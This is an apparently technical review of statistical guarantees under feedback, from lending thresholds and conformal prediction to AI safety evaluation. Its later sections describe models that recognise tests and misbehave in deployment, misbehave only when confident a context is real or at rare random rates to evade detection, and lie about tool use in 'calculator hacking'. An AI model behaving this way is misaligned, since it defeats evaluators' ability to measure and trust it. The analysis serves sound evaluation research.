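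L is the movement of the data divided by the movement of the predictor, so it depends on how one measures the distance between predictors. If L is 0.5 when the bank writes its predictions as fractions, it is 0.005 when the bank writes them as percentages. The coverage loss L·e stays the same, because e becomes 100 times larger as L becomes 100 times smaller. But the data requirement 1/(1 − L)² falls from 4 to 1.01. A lender with L = 2 could even move below the barrier by rescaling its credit scores, with no change in its borrowers.

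Mahrous and Di Pietro fix the distance in advance. This choice is natural in their lower-bound proofs, because the prediction is a probability and retraining sets it equal to the observed rate. A one-point change in the data then changes the next prediction by one point, so L measures the feedback over a full round, from the prediction to the data and back. This feedback determines whether retraining converges. Perdomo and colleagues' condition captures the same feedback for other models, because rescaling the predictor changes β/γ in the opposite direction to L, so the scale cancels. Mahrous and Di Pietro use a ratio that looks the same, but their β measures how the loss curves as the predictor changes, so the scale doesn't cancel.

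Their own synthetic model shows that the difference matters. Its outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.3 plus a multiple of the prediction θ. Suppose the multiple is 1.5, which is larger than any they used in this model. The total variation distance between two such distributions is at most 0.4 times the difference between their means, so L is 0.6 by the formal definition. With squared error, β/γ is 1, so their condition for convergence holds. A stable prediction exists at −0.6, but retraining from zero gives 0.3, 0.75 and then about 1.43, moving further from the stable prediction each time. This can't happen with squared error if the outcomes lie between 0 and 1 and the predictions are on the same scale, as in the lower-bound proofs.

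There is also more than one way to measure how much a predictor has changed. Two neural networks can have very different parameters but give identical outputs, and people who see only the outputs would react to both in the same way. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore measures the distance between networks by their outputs, and argues that none of the major applications justifies measuring it by parameters. In many applications, people react to the decision that follows from a prediction, which would call for a third measure.

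A bank could estimate the feedback directly by changing its prediction slightly, waiting for the reaction, retraining, and measuring how far the new prediction has moved. If a two-point change leads to a one-point change after retraining, the feedback is 0.5, regardless of the prediction's scale. When feedback is too strong, Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend limiting how much predictions affect decisions, since more data wouldn't help. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) supports this approach in theory, with a method that lets the user ensure convergence by adjusting a model parameter.

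### Relaxing a threshold in safe steps

Mahrous and Di Pietro let the data depend on the predictor but not on the threshold that turns its scores into prediction sets. Loan applicants, however, care mainly about the approval threshold, so each recalibration may change their behaviour again. In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) address this case by starting from a threshold that is certainly safe and gradually relaxing it.

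In their main example, a model predicts each applicant's risk of default, and the bank automatically approves those with a predicted risk of at most 1 − λ. Human reviewers handle the rest. The loss is the share of all applicants who get automatic approval and then default. At λ = 1 there are practically no automatic approvals, so the loss is zero. In each round, the bank collects n fresh cases under the current threshold λ_old, and then moves to the lowest λ for which

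R(λ_old, λ) + c + τ(λ_old − λ) ≤ α.

The first term is the empirical loss, meaning the loss that λ would have had on the fresh cases. The second is a confidence width for sampling error. With Hoeffding's inequality it is

c = √[ln(2T/δ) / (2n)],

where T is the largest possible number of rounds and δ is the allowed chance of a mistake in the whole process. The third term guards against the reaction to the new threshold. Li and colleagues assume that changing the deployed threshold by one unit changes the expected loss, for any fixed approval rule, by at most γ. The guard τ must be at least as large as γ.

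Suppose the bank wants to keep the loss below 30% and starts at λ = 1, with n = 2,000, T = 100, δ = 0.1, γ = 1.38 and τ = 1.5. The confidence width is 4.4 percentage points. On the fresh cases, a threshold of 0.85 would have had a loss of 3%. The three terms add up to

3% + 4.4% + 1.5 × 15% = 29.9%,

so the bank can lower the threshold to 0.85 but hardly any further. If the confidence width holds, the true loss on the old data is at most 7.4%, and the reaction adds at most 1.38 × 15%, or 20.7 points. The loss after the change is therefore at most 28.1%. In the next round, the bank measures the loss on applicants who have already reacted to 0.85. If they reacted less than the guard allowed for, there is room for another step.

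The general proof repeats this calculation for every round and adds up the chances of error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss stays below α in every round. The procedure stops when the next step would be too small to be useful, and the final loss is then within a chosen margin of α. Li and colleagues don't require γ to be below 1 because they control the loss at the threshold in use and make no claim about where endless retraining would lead.

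Li and colleagues tested the method on the same credit dataset, with equal numbers of defaulters and other borrowers. In the simulated reaction, applicants could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that was enough to get automatic approval. The target was a loss between 21.8% and 30%, with n = 2,000 and δ = 0.1. The researchers used a confidence width based on a normal approximation, which was narrower than Hoeffding's, and calculated that γ was at most 1.38. With τ = 1 or τ = 2, almost every run ended inside the target range. The failure rate exceeded the permitted 10% only at some values of τ below 0.5, which suggests that the calculated γ was much too cautious.

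A second experiment controlled the average of the worst 10% of losses, on data in which 6.4% of borrowers default. Averaging only the worst tenth makes the necessary guard ten times larger, raising it from 0.205 to 2.05. The method needed 10,000 cases per round, and its final losses were again within the target range.

Choosing τ is the hardest part in practice. Li and colleagues could calculate γ because they had written the reaction rule themselves. A real bank would have to rely on knowledge of its customers, and it could not learn from the first round how they react to a lower threshold. If the true γ in the worked example were 3 instead of 1.38, the first step could produce a loss of 52%. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, nobody had yet collected a real distribution map, so there is little evidence about how large such reactions usually are.

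Slow reactions also weaken the guarantee. Suppose a fifth of the people who have not yet adapted do so each month, and the full reaction will add 10 points to the loss. The first month's data would show an increase of only two points. A bank that treats this as the full reaction will relax its threshold too far, because its guard covers only the reaction to the next step. After a year, the data would include 93% of the reaction.

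### From lenders to evaluators

None of these papers deals with evaluating AI models, so applying them there is an inference. They would apply most directly when the deployed system is the AI model and its users are the ones who react. A chatbot's developer could start with a filter that blocks every request, relax it in steps, and grade new conversations after each step. Those conversations would include people rephrasing their requests to get past the filter. As with the bank, the developer would need a limit on how much each change to the filter could change what people ask.

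The mapping is less obvious when the evaluator's test rule is the deployed system and developers react by submitting different models.

| Element | Lending | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What is deployed | An approval threshold | A test with a pass mark |
| Who reacts | Applicants | Developers |
| One case | An applicant, with the later repayment or default | A submitted model, with its later behaviour in ordinary use |
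| Loss | An approved applicant defaults | An approved model proves unsafe |
| Stable point | Retraining on the resulting applicants leaves the rule unchanged | Recalibrating on the resulting models leaves the pass mark unchanged |

Under this mapping, an evaluator could start with a pass mark that no model meets and relax it in steps. But each case is now a whole model, and evaluators see far fewer models than banks see applicants. With 50 models per round, at most ten rounds and δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding width alone is 23 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take about 1,060 models per round. The evaluator also has to know how rejected models would have behaved, because relaxing the pass mark would let some of them through. Banks have a similar problem with applicants who never receive a loan, but the credit experiments avoided this problem because every outcome was already in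 the dataset.

The guarantees cover any reaction that shows up in the fresh calibration data. If developers train on last year's test items, for example, new items can reveal the lower performance that users would experience. The guarantees don't cover a model that behaves one way during calibration and another way in deployment. The transfer proof assumes in its first step that the calibration cases and later cases both come from D(f). If the model recognises the calibration cases as tests, they come from a different distribution, and the same proof gives only

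coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV(test, deployment) − L·e,

where the new term compares the two distributions for the same model f. For a pass/fail test with the same mix of tasks, it is again the size of the Evaluation Differential. Retraining can reduce e to zero without affecting it. A smaller L doesn't help either, since L limits the difference between two predictors, and here the predictor is the same in both settings.

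Whether the theory covers test recognition depends on how the evaluator grades the calibration cases. Suppose a new pass mark leads developers to choose versions that recognise tests, and the share of approved models that are unsafe in ordinary use rises from 2% to 20%. If the evaluator grades models on their behaviour in ordinary use, the next calibration set will reflect the increase, and Performative Risk Control will not relax the pass mark further unless the measured loss still leaves room below α. If the evaluator grades them with another test that they recognise, the additional unsafe models will pass again, and the measured loss will stay near 2%.

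## What can be guaranteed when the reaction is known or bounded in advance?

With the performative methods, an evaluator learns about a reaction by waiting for it to appear in fresh data. Sometimes the evaluator knows enough about the reaction to allow for it before release. The operator of a spam filter can list the tricks spammers use and calibrate against the worst of them. An engineer whose program picks its next experiment knows the rule it uses to choose, and can compute exact importance weights from that rule.

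### Calibrating against a list of manipulations

*Strategic Conformal Prediction* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) considers people who alter their inputs to influence a prediction. The method starts with a list of manipulations, or ways of altering an input. The list normally includes leaving the input unchanged.

1. Give each calibration case its worst conformity score, meaning the highest score over all the listed manipulations of its input, with the true answer unchanged.
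2. Take the usual conformal threshold from these worst scores.
3. For a new input, which someone may have altered, output every answer whose ordinary conformity score does not exceed the threshold.

The proof adds one step to the ranking argument for ordinary conformal prediction. The same fixed rule computes each case's worst score from that case alone, so the n + 1 worst scores are exchangeable. The future case's worst score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − α. When it is, the case's scores under all the listed manipulations are also at or below the threshold. The prediction set then contains the true answer whichever of these manipulations the person chose, even if the evaluator doesn't know which.

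Suppose a program estimates the value of used cars from their adverts. Flattering text raises its estimate by $400, and flattering photographs raise it by $600. The table gives the error for nine cars in hundreds of dollars, with a plus sign where the estimate is too high.

| Advert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +1 | +2 | −3 | +4 | +5 | −6 | +7 | −8 | +9 |
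| Flattering text | +5 | +6 | +1 | +8 | +9 | −2 | +11 | −4 | +13 |
| Flattering photographs | +7 | +8 | +3 | +10 | +11 | 0 | +13 | −2 | +15 |
| Largest error, ignoring sign | 7 | 8 | 3 | 10 | 11 | 6 | 13 | 8 | 15 |

With nine cases and a coverage target of 80%, the threshold is the eighth smallest absolute error. Calibrating on plain adverts gives an interval of $800 on either side of the estimate, and calibrating on the largest errors gives $1,300. If every seller used the photographs, the $800 interval would contain the true value for five of these nine cars, and the $1,300 interval for eight.

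The method assumes that manipulation does not change the true answer. It covers a seller who adds photographs, which don't make a car more valuable, but not one who repairs the engine, which does. It also assumes that the manipulations don't depend on the final threshold, although sellers who know the threshold may well respond to it. Csillag and colleagues suggest listing the response to every possible threshold, so that the real one is on the list whatever the calibration produces, but this can make the sets wider still. Mahrous and Di Pietro address the same behaviour in their equilibrium theory, where the sensitivity L stays low if manipulation takes a lot of money or effort.

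### What the wider sets cost

Csillag and colleagues tested the method on nine public datasets, with two prediction models and two kinds of simulated manipulation for each. The simulated people tried to rule out an unwelcome answer, as a spammer tries to rule out "spam". With a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction covered between 6% and 78% of cases across the 36 combinations, and the strategic version covered between 87% and 92%. The theorem predicts this result because the researchers tested the same manipulations they had listed.

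Set sizes are more informative. In one dataset, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, so there are only two possible answers. Under one kind of manipulation, the sets grew by an average of 1.65 answers, which means at least 65% of the new sets contained both. Such sets are of little use, although Csillag and colleagues describe the increases as small. Retraining the model on manipulated data reduced the increase to 0.99. On a bank marketing dataset, raising the retrained model's coverage from 73% to 90% added only 0.04 answers per set. The increase in set size therefore depends on how far a manipulation can move the model's scores, and a developer can reduce it by making the model harder to influence.

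### When the real manipulation is not on the list

If people do something that the evaluator didn't list, coverage is still at least

1 − α − d,

where d is the average total variation distance between the inputs that people really produce and those that the closest listed manipulation would produce. Suppose sellers use the flattering photographs for 85% of cars and an unlisted trick for the rest. Then d is 0.15, and the 80% guarantee falls to 65%.

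For a manipulation without any randomness, this bound sets the distance for a single case to 0 if the listed and real manipulations produce identical inputs and to 1 otherwise, however small the difference. Csillag and colleagues recommend random manipulations for this reason, but randomness helps only if the listed manipulation often produces exactly the same input as the real one. In their simulations, small departures from the list did little damage. The simulated people also made repeated attempts to improve their result. Coverage held when they made fewer attempts than the calibration allowed for and generally failed when they made more, unless the calibration already allowed for so many that extra attempts hardly mattered.

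An evaluator can list nearly every condition a model might face, omit the one where coverage fails, and see no sign of a problem. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), researchers calibrated 90% prediction sets on language models answering without peer pressure, then showed the models the answers of peers. Coverage fell to 73.9% when the peers unanimously gave wrong answers, but held in every other condition.

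### When a known rule chooses the next input

Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study a reaction that the evaluator knows exactly. A protein engineer measures the fitness, such as brightness, of n sequences, fits a model to the results, and uses it to choose a new sequence that should be fitter. The new input depends on the earlier data, so it isn't exchangeable with them. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift. The relation between a sequence and its fitness stays the same, because nature determines it.

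The engineer wrote the rule that picks the new sequence, and so knows the probability of picking each one. In the main experiments, this probability was proportional to exp(λ × predicted fitness). With λ = 2, a sequence is 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one whose predicted fitness is 0.5 lower. With λ = 6, it is 20 times as likely.

Ordinary importance weights assume one fixed deployment distribution, but here different data would have led to a different distribution. The weight of calibration case i is therefore

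(probability that the rule picks xᵢ after training on the other n cases) / (probability of xᵢ in the original data).

The other n cases include the new one, whose answer is unknown, so the engineer repeats the calculation for every candidate answer and keeps those whose conformity score does not exceed the weighted threshold. The resulting set has coverage of at least 1 − α for any prediction model, as long as the overlap condition holds. With 96 measurements and 111 candidate answers, a direct calculation requires fitting 97 × 111 = 10,767 models, but for some simple models 97 are enough. An engineer with plenty of data can avoid this repeated fitting by keeping a separate calibration set, because the model is then fixed before calibration and ordinary importance weights are valid again.

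Fannjiang and colleagues tested the method on a dataset with measurements of all 8,192 variants of a fluorescent protein, so they could check every design. Average coverage stayed close to the 90% target and never exceeded 92.4%. But when the rule strongly favoured high predictions and the model was trained on few measurements, many intervals contained the entire range of fitness in the data. In a second experiment, on virus shells for gene therapy, more than 17% of the designs had infinite intervals at the most aggressive setting. Both results reflect a lack of overlap between the sequences the rule chose and those the engineer had measured.

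### Any joint distribution, at a price

A system that learns from each new result will choose again, and the shifts accumulate. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, extend the argument to any number of steps. Imagine again that someone lays out all n + 1 cases without saying which came last. The chance that it was case i is

(total probability of the orderings that end with case i) / (total probability of all orderings).

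Prinster and colleagues prove that conformal prediction with these chances as weights has coverage of at least 1 − α for any joint distribution with a density. Exchangeability is the special case in which every weight is 1/(n + 1).

The theorem is less useful than it sounds because an evaluator must know how probable each ordering is, and distribution-free methods are attractive mainly because they don't require such knowledge. There are also far too many orderings. Ten calibration cases and one future case can be ordered in about 40 million ways, and with 99 calibration cases there are about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings.

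Both problems shrink when a known rule chooses the inputs and the relation between input and answer is stable, because the unknown part of the probability cancels. With 32 initial cases and five steps, the exact calculation still has about 52 million terms. Keeping only the factors for the two most recent steps reduces this to 1,332, but the guarantee is no longer exact. In simulated protein design, this approximation kept coverage above target for five rounds, while ordinary conformal prediction and the one-step method fell below target. With a neural network, using the last three or four steps maintained coverage for ten rounds, although some intervals were infinite.

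### Limiting the departure from a safe policy

These methods accept whatever rule the system follows and adjust the prediction sets. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, adjust the rule instead. They start with a safe policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions whose average loss is known to be acceptable, and a new policy that may perform better but that nobody has tried. The system then takes each action with a probability proportional to

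min(new probability, β × safe probability).

A small β reproduces the safe policy and a large one reproduces the new policy. Suppose a chatbot's safe policy gives cautious, detailed and speculative answers 80%, 15% and 5% of the time, and its new policy gives them 20%, 30% and 50% of the time. With β = 2, capping each of the new policy's probabilities at twice the safe policy's gives 20%, 30% and 10%. Dividing these by their sum gives 33%, 50% and 17%. If 40% of speculative answers are harmful and the others never are, the harm rate is 2% under the safe policy, 20% under the new one and 6.7% under the capped one.

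The system can estimate the last figure before it deploys the capped policy by weighting the losses it recorded under the safe policy. Each action's weight is its probability under the capped policy divided by its probability under the safe policy. The method starts from the safest value of β and raises it as long as the weighted loss, plus an allowance for the worst possible future case, stays below α. With α set to 10%, β could reach at most about 3.3 in this example, even with unlimited data.

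Because the data determine β, the guarantee contains an extra term:

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where B is the largest possible loss and ε measures the average relative change in β when one case replaces another. For α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 1%, the limit is 10.9%. The theorem also requires exact weights, which the researchers had to approximate in practice.

In one experiment, a system chose which records to learn from, with a 20% limit on choices that broke a constraint. It stayed within the limit on three datasets, and its predictions were sometimes more accurate than those made without a limit. In another, a small language model proposed sequences for an artificial problem that imitates biomolecular design. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. Limits above 60% slightly improved the results, because the model wasted fewer trials. Limits this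 loose help save laboratory time, but results obtained with them are weak evidence of whether the method could enforce a harm rate of 0.1%. A third experiment used a related method to remove doubtful claims from medical answers. It kept the share of false claims at or below the target and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives.

An AI developer could use the previous model as the safe policy. But if the evidence for its safety came from tests it recognised, the calibration data would understate its losses and the new limit would also be wrong. Records from ordinary use would avoid this problem if users keep making the same kinds of request.

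### Certifying the worst framing

Strategic conformal prediction suggests a way to test a model that reacts to cues. The evaluator treats framings of a task as the manipulations, runs every task under each framing, and counts a task as failed if the model fails under any of them. If the model is a fixed function of the whole prompt, the proof still holds, and the resulting limit on failures applies to new tasks of the same kind under any listed framing. This use of the method is fair as long as the list contains the framings users will produce.

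When each task is run under several framings, the sample size is the number of tasks, not the number of runs. If a model passes 3,000 tasks under five framings each, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 0.1%, whereas 15,000 independent runs without a failure would give 0.02%. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) reports a test of the language model Minerva-7B on falsehoods about 25 facts, with each falsehood asserted in five ways. The model made 18 errors when the prompt presupposed the falsehood and between one and four under each of the other framings. Its error rate over all 125 prompts was therefore between 18% and 27%, but it failed on at least 72% of the facts under one or more framings. According to the paper, a binomial interval based on 125 prompts would be too narrow.

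Scoring each task by its worst framing can also be too strict. Suppose five framings each cause failures on a different 2% of tasks. The worst-framing failure rate is then 10%, which is the right figure for attackers who choose a framing to suit the task. If users' framings don't depend on the task, the deployment rate can't exceed 2%. In that case the evaluator can compute a separate 95% upper limit for each framing and report the highest. The evaluator doesn't need to correct for the number of framings, because the limit for the true worst framing is already correct 95% of the time. Scoring by the worst framing also raises the measured failure rate when failures are random. A model that fails independently 5% of the time under each of five framings will fail at least once on 23% of tasks.

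The choice of framings matters too. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* tested four open-weight models on 199 harmful requests in English and five Indian languages. Compared with a plain prompt, the refusal rate rose by 2.5 percentage points when a note said that the company logged responses, by 7.1 points when the note added that a safety team reviewed them, and by 13.8 points when it announced a formal safety evaluation. On average, the models therefore complied with harmful requests most often under the plain prompt, which is also the closest to ordinary use. An evaluator who used only the announced test would have overestimated the models' safety.

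For needless refusals, the same list is misleading in the other direction, because a worst-case limit would reflect a framing that no user sends. In the Indian languages, the models refused 6.9% of harmless requests after the plain prompt and 11.3% after the announcement of a test. The evaluator can leave such framings out without making the guarantee less valid for deployment.

A new framing must also leave the task unchanged. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) sets out an audit of paired prompts, in which reviewers mark a pair down if, for instance, one prompt asks how to do something and the other asks why it is dangerous. A failure on one is weak evidence about the other. Even careful rewording can affect results. When Nayan and colleagues tested whether models could tell they were under a developer's oversight, neutral paraphrases of the questions significantly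 lowered the accuracy of 13 of the 36 models.

Worst-case certification fails when the model recognises every framing as a test. In the example from Vishwarupe and colleagues, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and 25% of deployment runs. If all five framings look like tests, and the model schemes on the same tasks each time, the worst-framing rate is 5%, and adding a sixth recognisable framing wouldn't change it. A note saying "this is a real situation" doesn't solve the problem either, because real users rarely write such notes and the models in Nayan's study became more cautious when they read one.

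### What access to the decision rule would add

An evaluator who can't list the real framings could try using the model's own rule for choosing responses. That rule is often available for a language model, because anyone who has the parameters can compute the probability of a given response to a given prompt. With a recorded deployment prompt, the evaluator could weight each test response by its probability after the deployment prompt divided by its probability after the test prompt. The weighted failure rate would then be correct on average for that deployment prompt, provided that every harmful response has some chance of appearing in the test.

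But the weights can be very large. If a harmful response has a probability of 0.1% in the test and 20% in deployment, its weight is 200, and 3,000 tests will contain only about three such responses. For an agent that takes many steps, the ratios at each step multiply, so a ratio of 1.2 at each of 50 steps gives a weight of about 9,100.

An evaluator who has realistic deployment prompts could also run the model on them directly. Weighting is therefore most useful when carrying out the model's actions would be dangerous or expensive. In most evaluations, realistic prompts are scarce because an evaluator can't tell from the model's parameters what users will send or which of the many possible cues matter.

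Developers' reactions are harder to describe this way. An evaluator can work out the effect of a script that always releases the best-scoring of 20 versions, because the rule is known. But nobody can write down the probabilities of what a team of engineers will decide to build next after reading the scores.

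## Can a test be made indistinguishable from ordinary use?

Running a task under many framings doesn't help if the model recognises all of them as tests. An evaluator can instead try to remove the cues that reveal a test. If test and deployment contexts had the same distribution, the model's intentions wouldn't matter, because a fixed model would show each behaviour equally often in both.

### The indistinguishability bound

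This also holds approximately. A context here means everything the model receives, including the system prompt, the conversation, files and tool outputs. Let P be the distribution of contexts in the test and Q the distribution in deployment. For any behaviour of a fixed model,

|rate in the test − rate in deployment| ≤ TV(P, Q).

The proof takes three steps.

1. It is possible to draw a test context and a deployment context together so that each has its correct distribution and the two are identical with probability 1 − TV(P, Q). This is a standard fact about total variation distance.
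2. When the two contexts are identical, the model shows the behaviour with the same probability in both.
3. When they differ, those probabilities can differ by at most 1, and this happens with probability TV(P, Q).

The proof holds whatever the model wants, because even a model that schemes or misbehaves at random assigns some probability to the behaviour in each context. If the distance is 0.02 and the failure rate in the test is 1%, the failure rate in deployment is at most 3%. When both settings use the same tasks, the distance also limits the size of the Evaluation Differential (ED).

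Small differences between simulated and real tool responses can add up over a long agentic run. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), a paper on detecting a tampered model, uses the fact that the distance for N independent samples is at most N times the distance for one. A similar bound applies to a run of tool calls if each simulated response is close to the real one, given everything before it. With 200 calls and a distance of 0.001 per call, the distance for the whole run is at most 0.2.

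A model can exploit even a small difference between tests and ordinary use. *Deployment Awareness* describes a model that behaves well by default and misbehaves only when it is confident that a situation is real. If it can confidently recognise 1% of deployment contexts as real, it passes every test and misbehaves in 1% of ordinary use. Removing artificial cues from the tests doesn't help, because the model never has to recognise a test. The evaluator would have to reproduce the contexts that look unmistakably real. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) likewise finds that running more tests may not improve the chance of catching a model that can partly distinguish tests from ordinary use.

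*Deployment Awareness* adds that even at distance zero, a model can probably escape detection by misbehaving at random and very rarely. A model that misbehaves once in 10,000 interactions would still do so about 100 times per million in deployment. This doesn't contradict the bound, since the rate is the same in both settings. To catch such a model, the evaluator needs to run more tests, because making them more realistic wouldn't help.

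### A detector can only prove a difference

To use the bound, an evaluator needs an upper limit on the distance, but experiments mostly provide lower limits. Suppose a detector labels a share p of test contexts and a share q of deployment contexts as tests. Receiving that label is an event, so the distance is at least |p − q|. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) extends this argument to account for sampling error.

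In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), GPT-5.2 classified records of its own behaviour. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from each kind of traditional evaluation as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The distance is therefore at least 0.989 − 0.054, or about 0.93. This makes the bound almost useless for those evaluations, since it would allow a model that never fails in the test to fail in more than nine out of ten real conversations.

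The detector relied largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called solution.py, so much of the distance may come from the tasks. The figure doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaves differently when tested.

If a detector does no better than chance, the total variation distance between test inputs and ordinary inputs could still be anything from 0 to 1, because the tested model may notice a difference that the detector missed. Better statistics can't narrow this range. Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, prove that for continuous distributions, any distribution-free 95% upper limit on the distance must equal 1 at least 95% of the time, even when the two distributions are identical.

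Two lists of a trillion prompts each could be drawn from the same broad source and have no prompt in common. If the test uses one list and deployment the other, the distance between them is 1, yet a few thousand samples from each would look like samples from a single source. A valid upper limit on the distance has to allow for this possibility. A model that memorised the test list during training could tell the lists apart, although an outsider with only the samples could not.

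The theorem doesn't strictly apply to text, which is discrete, but long prompts rarely repeat. Hore and Barber note that with K possible values, telling whether two distributions are identical or a fixed distance apart can take on the order of K^(2/3) samples. For prompts of ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000, that is more than 10²⁶ samples.

An evaluator can get an upper limit by comparing the contexts less precisely. Hore and Barber add the same random noise to both sets of data and measure the distance between the noisy versions. With 1,000 samples of each, the 95% upper limit is that measured distance plus 5.5 percentage points. In data with many independent dimensions, however, the measured distance stays close to 1 unless the evaluator adds a lot of noise. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) sorts tasks into a fixed list of categories and compares how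 common each category is in testing and deployment. Both methods leave out fine detail, so they limit a change in behaviour only if the model doesn't react to that detail. For example, the model could react to a single phrase that the noise obscures or the categories don't record.

### Replaying real conversations

Instead of writing prompts that look real, Williams and colleagues reuse real ones. Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps.

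1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with an older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a grading procedure for each kind, and use its rate in the simulation as the forecast for deployment.
5. After release, apply the same procedure to real conversations with the new model and compare.

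The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. The users had all allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI removed identifying information first. The sample left out business customers, programmers using the API, and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts apply best to the remaining traffic. An AI grader checked each reply for 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about the use of tools.

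By OpenAI's measures, simulated conversations look much more like ordinary use than traditional tests do. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests. Explicit reasoning about being in an alignment evaluation appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment evaluations. Metagaming, or reasoning about oversight, appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62% to 76% of samples from the traditional evaluations. On all three measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

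These results show only that one detector found little difference. In the awareness experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had started. In a forecast, the new model continues conversations that contain an older model's replies, and it might recognise that it didn't write them. The simulation may also lack some of the faults of real use, such as failing tools and unexpectedly edited files. A reply in a forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that these faults make models suspect a test, and that models were suspicious less often in simulation because it had fewer of them.

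### How accurate were the forecasts?

Across 60 combinations of category and model, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour, predicted it correctly in seven.

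The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats the previous model's rates. The table shows the rates for some of the categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Rate in previous model | Simulation forecast | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
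|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the previous model's rates, but the results did not support it. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It was more useful where behaviour changed, doing better in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The test of a second hypothesis, that the simulation would beat forecasts based on the existing test, gave p = 0.047. Williams and colleagues don't count that result as confirmation because they had corrected errors in the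 analysis after seeing the outcomes.

The researchers made the forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but not entirely before GPT-5.4 was released. They registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved the simulation after the release, and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They also made corrections that affected the results. Before these, the p-value for the first hypothesis was 0.20. One correction replaced a mistyped previous rate for fabricated facts, an error that had favoured the simulation.

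The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking, which means using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. GPT-5.4 did this 21 times as often as the simulation predicted. A confidence interval around the forecast would not have included the actual rate. If the simulation used about 200,000 conversations, the forecast rests on about three cases, and its 95% upper limit is 3.9 per 100,000. The actual rate was nine times that limit.

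The indistinguishability bound allows errors like this even when the simulation is very realistic. The forecast and the actual rate differed by 33.5 cases per 100,000, so a distance of only 0.0003 between simulated and real contexts would be enough to allow the error. A detector that compares label rates of 5.1% and 5.4% can't rule out a distance that small.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This ruled out changes in what users asked, so any remaining gap between simulated and actual rates had to come from the simulation environment. The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. Without the errors it introduced, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the main problem was a difference in the software used to run the model, which they have since fixed. The fix is encouraging,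 but a developer can measure this error directly only after release.

For forecasts to serve as safety limits, any errors must also be overestimates. For GPT-5.4, 12 of the 20 forecasts were too low. Multiplying every forecast by 3.6 would have produced a valid upper limit in 19 categories, but covering calculator hacking as well would have required a factor of 21.

There is less evidence that the search can find new kinds of misbehaviour. It would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. This was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in the traffic it studied, so the search has succeeded on only one known case. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. Williams and colleagues conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies, provided that the search catches anything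 that appears at least ten times in the sample.

### Simulated tools and public conversations

Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its next step may depend on files, websites or services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools instead, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool responses and read-only versions of network services.

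A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the simulation fooled the judge in 11.6% of pairs. With all of it, the simulation fooled the judge in 49.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Such a win rate also gives a lower limit on the distance. If the distance is d, then with probability at least (1 − d)² the real and simulated items could be swapped without changing the pair, so the judge can only guess. The win rate w is therefore at least (1 − d)²/2, which means that

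d ≥ 1 − √(2w).

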